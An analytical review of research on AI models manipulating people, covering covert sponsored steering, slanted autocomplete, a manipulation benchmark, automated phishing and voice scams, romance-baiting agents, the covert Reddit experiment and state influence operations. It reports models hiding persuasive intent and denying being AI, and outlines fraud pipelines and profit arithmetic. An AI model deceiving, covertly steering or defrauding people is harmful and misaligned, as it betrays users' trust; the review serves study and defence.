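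The cards were also one-sided, and the study had no neutral assistant, so it measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted material, not what a hidden aim adds to an honest assistant. Its largest effect was in finance, where the share of people who became more committed to their first choice rose from 17% to 49%, an almost fivefold increase in the odds. Part of that increase may be due to weak cards. In health, where the cards were presented as reviews from other users, they were much more persuasive, and the model without tactics did slightly worse than the cards.

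Many participants did not recognise the slant. People in the policy studies rated the chatbot's balance and objectivity at an average of 3.7 out of 5 without the instruction to manipulate and 3.5 with it. In the health studies the ratings were about 2.5, and people also found the model repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical topics made the model stick closely to its instructions. Being repetitive and unhelpful may make an assistant less persuasive and its slant easier to notice.

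Indian participants also differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to commit themselves or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they show that Indians in the sample responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not whether the model influenced them more or less. The policies also varied by country. The finding is weak evidence about where people are most susceptible, but it is a good reason to test in more places.

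### Sponsored recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on commercial steering. In the study, 2,012 American ebook readers were asked to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer secretly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others each talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

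The last column of the table shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. This detection score is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
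| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 points. The five models did not differ reliably. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, though those who did could usually name the right book.

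When the chatbot hid its intention, it was about half as likely to be found out, but its influence fell by 20.5 points because it promoted sponsored books less strongly. It wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about others, compared with 67 more when it didn't hide its intention. A sponsor who fears exposure might still prefer the covert version, since it sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

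Much of the steering consisted of making unsponsored books sound worse. The models added caveats to these books or described them in a flat sentence or two, and shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. The models almost always praised the sponsored book, so the effect of praise is hard to judge. They rarely made things up, so a shopper who checked every statement would find little that was false. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, true but selective claims misled people.

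More than half of people still chose a sponsored book after being warned and shown labels on the sponsored books. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Disclosure may have helped somewhat, because the standard errors are consistent with a reduction of about 12 points and the labelled and unlabelled versions ran in separate experiments a few weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. The labels marked the sponsored books but did not show that the chatbot slanted how it talked about all the books.

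Participants could swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, whichever version they had used. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But most people preferred a dollar to a book, even though the catalogue's books cost $7.40 on average, so they may not have cared much which book they got, and weak preferences are easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and it fell just as far among people who had seen the labels.

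The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect a choice, but not that the buyers were worse off. The sponsored books were a random selection from those that matched each request, so on average they suited the reader as well as the other matches did. A real sponsor might pay because buyers would not choose its product on merit. Such a product would be harder to sell, but a seller could match products to buyers or tailor the pitch, as advertisers already do.

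Users may be able to defend themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a table request of about 30 tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table gives each product the same columns, which would make it harder to neglect the alternatives. But the test involved no real shoppers, and few people would think to protect themselves from an assistant they believe is impartial.

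### Suggestions that write for the user

A writing assistant can influence people just by suggesting their next few words, which they can accept or replace with their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant changed both the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

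That did not show whether the suggestions themselves had an effect or only the arguments in them. Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, tested this in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, one received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and one read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

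People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so the information in the suggestions doesn't explain their whole effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions.

The second experiment recorded people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before they wrote about the topic. Opinions again moved towards the side the assistant favoured, but did not move in the control group. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced and denied that they had been influenced. Telling people about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote, did not reduce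 the shift. Disclosure also had no reliable effect in the quite different setting of sponsored books.

The experiments do not show why writing with a slanted tool changes people's opinions. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have the tool's arguments fresh in mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another possibility. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had already determined which ideas they considered. That would fit the shift in opinion among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had still read them, although the study was not designed to establish causes.

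All these measurements were taken soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or builds up in someone who uses the same tool every day. The suggestions were also deliberately one-sided. An ordinary email program with a slight slant might affect each user much less but reach far more users.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Benchmarks of manipulation avoid the cost and risk of such trials by using simulated users. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios, such as a consumer asking for advice or a lonely person looking for support. A prompt hidden from the user gave each model its main objective. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics.

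Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine models. These four were also among the five most capable models on a public leaderboard. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower, so a capable model is not necessarily manipulative. The most common tactics were subtle, including flattery and hiding the model's real purpose, and no model flatly denied facts.

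A model can score high without influencing anyone, because the judge read its private reasoning as well as its replies, and a plan that never reached the user could raise the score. The score may also partly reflect how faithfully a model follows its operator's instructions. Yue and colleagues include a resistance index for the simulated user, which fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages. But GPT-4o played the user, so the index describes that model's behavior rather than a person's.

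Real people may respond quite differently from simulated ones. In the benchmark, emotional blackmail was the tactic most closely associated with a loss of resistance. In the Google DeepMind trials, appeals to guilt, probably the nearest equivalent, were associated with less change of belief. Models also seem to manipulate simulated people more. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 8.8% to 22.3% when the model was not instructed to manipulate, and from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was. They think the simulated participants conversed differently from real ones.

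Benchmarks are more useful for comparing what models do under particular instructions. Yue and colleagues found that both malicious and benign system prompts considerably changed DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics. Testing a model without a shop's instructions may therefore reveal little about how the shop's assistant built on that model behaves.

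## Agents with tools in fraud and social engineering

An agent with tools can seek people out, whereas a shop's assistant can steer only those who come to it. This makes the agent useful for social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into handing over money, information or access. The most common form is phishing, which uses a fraudulent message to get someone to follow a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and voice phishing is done by telephone.

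Tools let an agent do jobs that a fraudster would otherwise do. With a search tool, it can gather facts about the target and infer more from them. It can then make contact through an email or messaging tool, or talk by phone using speech software. Stored notes and a schedule let it keep up a conversation for days and write again, unprompted, when the target stops replying. An operator can also run many copies at once, and so hold more conversations than the few a person could manage.

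Agents with tools could increase fraud by raising the success rate per target, lowering the cost per target, or increasing the number of targets. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a system that deceives people no better than a human does can still do more harm if it is cheap.

### Phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process of spear phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their agent searched the web for each target, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email. The 101 participants, recruited around universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that these would imitate phishing. Of those sent an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for the agent's emails. The rate was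 56% when a person could correct the agent's emails before they were sent.

The agent therefore matched the experts, but with about 25 people per group, the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the agent wrote one for each person.

A much larger trial found that a human did better than the models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular security training. Given only email addresses, small open models read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. For comparison, a security researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each.

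| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the third row, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

Having a model write the generic email brought no gain. Automated personalisation made the emails nearly twice as effective among people with public information online, who were the only people who could receive a personalised email. Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people from this group, and about 6% clicked. Personalisation added about 4.5 percentage points. In the study's headline result, personalisation seems to have almost tripled the click rate, but most of the people who received a generic email in that comparison had no public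 information online.

More information about a target did not make the models' emails more effective. Among the third of people with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on a personalised email, compared with more than 12% of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that emails based on long profiles kept fewer concrete details and matched the person's actual work less closely. A larger model might make better use of a long profile.

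Accurate details seem to make a phishing email more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers supplied facts about their jobs and then judged phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using those facts. The emails contained increasing amounts of this information, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three increases made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that participants said they would click. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake phishing, so the study measures how plausible the emails seemed rather than how often people would be fooled.

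Fraudsters often target older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 model-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial shows that model-written emails can work on older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether using a model made the emails more effective.

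### Growth through lower costs

The 2024 trial, in which the agent and the experts had the same click rate, is a convenient case for separating cost from success. Heiding and colleagues model a fraudster's earnings in a way that comes down to this:

*profit per target = chance of a click × chance that a click pays × payoff − cost*

They assume a payoff of $136 per successful fraud. They also assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure they borrow from legitimate online marketing because no good estimate exists for fraud. For labour, they use an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. An expert's email takes half an hour and costs about $2.75, while an automated one takes a minute of human time and costs about $0.14. With a click rate of 54% in both cases:

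- By hand: 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 − $2.75 = a loss of $1.02 per target
- Automated: 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.14 = a profit of $1.59 per target

At these costs, a handwritten email needs a click rate of 86% to break even, while an automated one needs about 4%, roughly what generic emails achieved in Germany. Automation therefore makes email fraud profitable even if the emails are no more convincing. It also makes it worthwhile to target people who were not worth approaching before.

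The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The German researcher spent only seven minutes on each email, and 24.2% of recipients clicked. At the same Russian wage, payoff and payment rate, such emails would earn about 12 cents per target, so handwritten spear phishing can be profitable. The automated emails cost about three cents each and would earn about 30 cents, even though their click rate was less than half as high. The difference in volume is larger, since a person working at that pace writes eight or nine emails an hour, while the models wrote about 80 an hour on one graphics processor. An attacker could increase that number by renting more processors.

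Heiding and colleagues expect their profit estimates to be too high because the estimates leave out the work of turning a click into money. They estimate that the system cost $16,120 to build, which an operator would recover after about 10,000 targets under the assumptions above. The profits might not last if people and companies adapt.

Defenders can also use models to detect phishing. In the journal version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, a rate that would make a filter unusable. The German university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails.

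### Winning trust over a week

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend people online over weeks or months and then draw them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an agent could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from one university's circles, texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that the study was about online relationships and that both partners were human, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used summaries of earlier days, replied with human-like delays and could restart a lapsed conversation.

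Participants trusted the agent more than the human partner on a combined measure, and the differences were clearest in emotional trust and felt connection. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten people (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%).

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The agent recommended a productivity tool and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so people may have found the agent's app more useful.

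The agent's advantage may have come partly from effort, since software doesn't tire and a person doing a job may have put in less. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of all their messages, and several praised it as attentive and a good listener. Speed and volume also explained much of the models' lead over debaters. This trial can't separate the effect of effort from that of any greater skill at winning trust.

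After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people who had voiced suspicions during the week had mostly accepted the agent's excuses. It may also mean that the signs were noticeable but people needed a reason to look for them. Asking the partner would not have helped, because when the team told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person in separate tests, none admitted to being an AI in any trial.

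### Telephone calls

Voice phishing used to need a trained person on every call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) asked 4,100 American adults to judge a recording or transcript of a scam call, made either by a person or by one of six AI voice systems. Overall, 16.5% said they would comply with the caller's request or were unsure. The figure reached 36% for a cloned voice playing a relative in distress, although everyone in that group heard the same recording rather than an imitation of their own relative.

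*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary, reports that the best AI voices did about as well as human ones in many of the comparisons. The caller's perceived persuasiveness was a better predictor of compliance than how human the voice sounded. Listeners were also poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They identified 70% of the AI voices as AI, but they also took human callers for AI more than half the time, so they were mostly suspicious of everyone.

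The evidence for a higher success rate is therefore weak, and Heiding and colleagues see the main risk in the economics of automation. They estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make $1 to $3. But much telephone fraud could come from countries with lower wages. The Russian wage in the email study was $29 below the American one. If the voice estimate uses a similar American wage, a caller on the Russian wage would make about $2 an hour, about as much as the AI systems. The clearer advantage of automation is that the operator can add callers without recruiting anyone. At $1 to $3 an hour, a single line would have to run day and night for 226 to 655 days to repay the cost of development, but a hundred lines would take only a few days.

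Answering a live call is different from judging a recording because the caller can respond to doubts and the person can hang up. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics with 4,300 American adults. The experiment shows that the technology works at that scale, but the calls didn't involve fraud, so it doesn't show how many people would fall for a scam.

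### What criminals do with models

The most detailed evidence of real use comes from people who worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of them, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to run scams. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use it to handle several victims at once. Reuters journalists who worked alongside Heiding and Lermen also documented captors forcing people they had abducted to use language models to defraud others.

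Nobody in the interviews described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that the alternative to automation was paid labour. There is plenty of work to automate if prices fall. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. Senior staff handled the final stage, when victims hand over their money, which insiders considered too important to delegate to software. The interviews ended in 2025, so they can't show how far automation has gone since.

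AI companies publish reports on misuse of their own products. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and that Anthropic has described similar efforts. These reports give the number of networks caught, but not the number of victims or the size of their losses. A company can see only what its own users ask its model to write, and it rarely learns whether anyone replied or paid. Czybik and colleagues used models that anyone can download for all their personalised phishing, so no AI company could have noticed it.

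The early stages of a romance scam can look innocent even on a company's own service. Gressel and colleagues ran moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 model-written conversations that imitated the befriending stage. The tools flagged a few for other reasons, such as supposed harassment, but identified none as a scam. A company would have a better chance of detecting the scam if it examined a whole account, with dozens of such friendships running at once.

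Official statistics record losses from fraud but not how it was done. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, about 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. Reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so much of both periods came before criminals had easy access to a capable chatbot. Changes in how many victims report fraud also affect these totals. To estimate how much language models have added, investigators would have to record whether the criminals used one, which victims seldom know.

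## False accounts, political campaigns and the problem of reach

A fraud can be profitable if one person in several hundred falls for it, but swinging an election requires influencing thousands. Language models let one operator run hundreds of accounts or hold thousands of conversations at once, but they help much less with getting anyone to read the posts or answer the messages.

### Many voices from one model

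A server can process many texts at once, and the software keeps a transcript of each conversation. To run a false account, an operator gives the model a description of an invented person and a record of that person's posts so far. The software then finds posts to answer, has the model draft replies, and publishes them after a realistic delay. A controlling program can also assign the accounts different roles, so that one makes a claim and several others agree.

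Propagandists did all this before language models existed, but they had to pay people to write the posts or let simple bots repeat the same text, which is easy to spot. A model can give every account its own voice for a few cents. That doesn't give any of the accounts an audience:

*people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who are persuaded*

The persuasion trials measured only the last term, because the researchers paid people to take part. Even the most persuasive message has no effect if nobody engages with it.

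### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested models on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. They did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider award a "delta" to the comment that changed their mind. According to the researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, their accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

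The software randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. In the personalised version, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred five traits. In every version, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before one of the accounts posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

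| Version | What the model had | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Community style | The post, and fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human members | – | 2.7% |

Personal data added 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 posts per version, the true difference could be anything from about seven points worse to nine or ten points better, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the small gains from personalisation in the British trials. The version trained to imitate successful comments did worst, and imitation had not helped in those trials either. But this version used only GPT-4o, while the others used three models, so the training may not be the cause.

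The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between versions, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human commenters. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones. The researchers therefore also compared the models with individual members who had made at least 30 comments, and the generic version still did better than about 98% of them. They discarded 583 posts, more than half the total, that had since been deleted. If posters who were willing to change their minds were less likely to delete their posts, discarding the deleted ones would raise the models' success rate.

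A delta also requires less than a change of mind in ordinary politics. A poster can award one for reconsidering a single aspect of an opinion, and nobody asked these posters a month later what they believed. More importantly for reach, they had asked strangers to argue with them and were reading the replies, whereas a campaign usually has to buy that attention.

The accounts also lied about who was writing. Linch lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Inventing a life story is manipulation, because readers can't properly weigh testimony about events that never happened. The invented stories may also have helped the accounts earn some of their deltas, so the success rates don't measure the quality of the arguments alone.

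The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum's members only after it ended. Members therefore could not refuse to take part or to have their past comments profiled. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. Members protested when the moderators told them in April 2025, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university at first declined to block publication, but the researchers then decided not to publish.

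The experiment's strongest evidence concerns how long such accounts can go unnoticed. According to the abstract, no forum member suggested during the four months that an AI had written the comments, and the accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

### A propaganda site before and after

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real propaganda operation. DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia, posed as an American news outlet and in 2023 began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

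The model therefore appears to have helped the site publish more articles without lowering their quality. But comparing one site before and after a change can't rule out other causes, such as more money or staff. Researchers also showed the articles to the survey participants, so the answers don't show how many people the site reached or influenced by itself.

### What OpenAI has found on its own service

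Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, rating them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. As Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains, an operation at step 1 has spread only within one community or platform, while one at step 6 has triggered a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. The scale measures how far material spreads, so a high rating does not mean that anyone believed it.

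None of the first five operations scored above 2. Later ones often did little better. OpenAI found that in one network resembling earlier Chinese operations, the only replies to a post often came from the network's own accounts. A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News ran an X account named Newstop Africa, which had 172 followers in August 2025 and no post with more than four retweets. The operation's videos did better, with about 255,000 YouTube views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

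Operators may reach more people by borrowing the reputation of an established organization. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the institute's website listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of the posts still had few views, and OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of step 3.

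### The Russian and Iranian networks of October 2026

Two operations then scored much higher. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), OpenAI rated a Russian network 5 and an Iranian network's articles 4. These were the first campaigns OpenAI considered high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They seem to have written much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings,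 and some of these claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have posed as the local education authority in emails telling schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI does not take their claims of success at face value.

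The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments only 2.

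That contrast is informative because the same people used the same company's models for both jobs. The articles reached more people because they appeared in publications that already had readers. OpenAI also reports that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that place material in real media tend to reach more people than those that rely on false accounts. A model may still have helped get the articles published. Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, told the American broadcaster NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

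Nobody has measured whether readers of these stories changed their minds. It is also unclear how much AI added to the operations' reach, since neither had a version without AI for comparison. OpenAI believes both closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

### Warnings about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of more ambitious manipulation by AI swarms in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. They fear that such agents could join online communities and create a false impression that most members agree.

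The operations that OpenAI caught look very different, because people ran them and used a chatbot as a writer and office assistant. The Zurich system was closer, since it automatically chose posts, profiled the people who wrote them and selected replies. But it tested single comments and its accounts did not support one another, so it can't show whether apparent agreement among many accounts would add to the effect of one good argument.

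This record doesn't rule out swarms. Like fraudsters, operators can avoid an AI company's scrutiny by using open models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, which an open model might have written. But a swarm would need people to read its posts. Its accounts might find readers in a small forum, where a dozen members can seem like a majority. On a large platform, they might talk mostly to one another, as the accounts in earlier networks did.

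### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns can use models openly, and in the 2026 American midterm elections some used them to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the vote, quotes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. Campaigns give the models approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The models can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

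In the one campaign with published figures, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Of every 10,000 targeted voters, 170 would have replied and 17 to 34 would have continued for an hour. Counting only the hour-long conversations understates useful contact, because conversations in the British trials lasted only about nine minutes.

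Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot persuaded 4% of those who replied. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would gain about seven supporters for every 10,000 people it texted. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would add three or four more, and so would raising the reply rate by 50%, to 2.55%.

A reply rate also doesn't measure whether the conversations worked, since people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. To find out, a campaign could text a random half of its list and have an independent pollster survey both halves. Comparing the two halves, including people who never replied to the texts, would measure the effect of texting as campaigns do it.

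### The cost of a persuaded voter

Texting is only one way to reach people, and campaigns compare methods by what each persuaded voter costs. For a chatbot:

*cost per persuaded voter = (cost of reaching a person + cost of running the chat) / share persuaded*

In an invented example, a campaign pays $2.00 per person to start a conversation and $0.05 to run the model, which persuades 4 people in 100. Each persuaded voter costs $2.05 / 0.04, or about $51, of which $50 is the cost of reach. A free model would save just over a dollar per persuaded voter. A model that persuaded 8 people in 100 would halve the cost to about $26, so persuasiveness matters even when nearly all the money goes on reach.

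In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made such an estimate with real costs. They first ran two survey experiments on more than 10,000 Americans. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points straight away and was still about 5 points higher a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

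The researchers then paid to bring people to a chatbot through adverts on Meta's platforms, similar adverts that offered $1 for a conversation, and the paid research site Prolific. They compared these three methods with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. The table gives the estimates from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Method | Cost per chat or advert view | Assumed lasting gain in support | Cost per persuaded voter |
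|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube adverts | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the later journal version gives a cost range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, 2% or less of the total.

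The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on assumptions about how much of each effect would remain outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advert. The middle estimate was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, because campaign contact often has little effect in practice. They assumed that 100% of the chatbots' effect would remain.

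Using 14% for the adverts reduces their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. Even if the adverts keep only 1% of their effect, the chatbots are no longer cheaper if they keep less than about half of theirs (for Prolific) or three-quarters (for the unpaid Meta adverts). Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did. The estimate is good evidence that reaching people costs far more than computation, but weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than adverts.

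A campaign is limited by the number of people willing to talk to a chatbot, as well as by price. The paid Meta advert reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. Reaching every active American user of Prolific would persuade only about 5,500. These people would have changed their opinion on a single policy, and a voter who changes their mind about tuition fees may still vote for the same party.

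### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

Simon argues that making a message persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments have volunteered to read long messages, and that they trust the chatbot by default and may not hold their opinions strongly. Outside an experiment, a message competes with everything else on someone's phone, and rival campaigns can use the same models to argue back.

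The point about attention has good support in the 1.7% reply rate, the 0.9% who talked to Chen and colleagues' chatbot, and the Iranian comments that hardly anyone answered. The point about trust is plausible but less certain. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, so the label alone may matter little. People might still be more suspicious of a message from a known political campaign than of one in a university survey.

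Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

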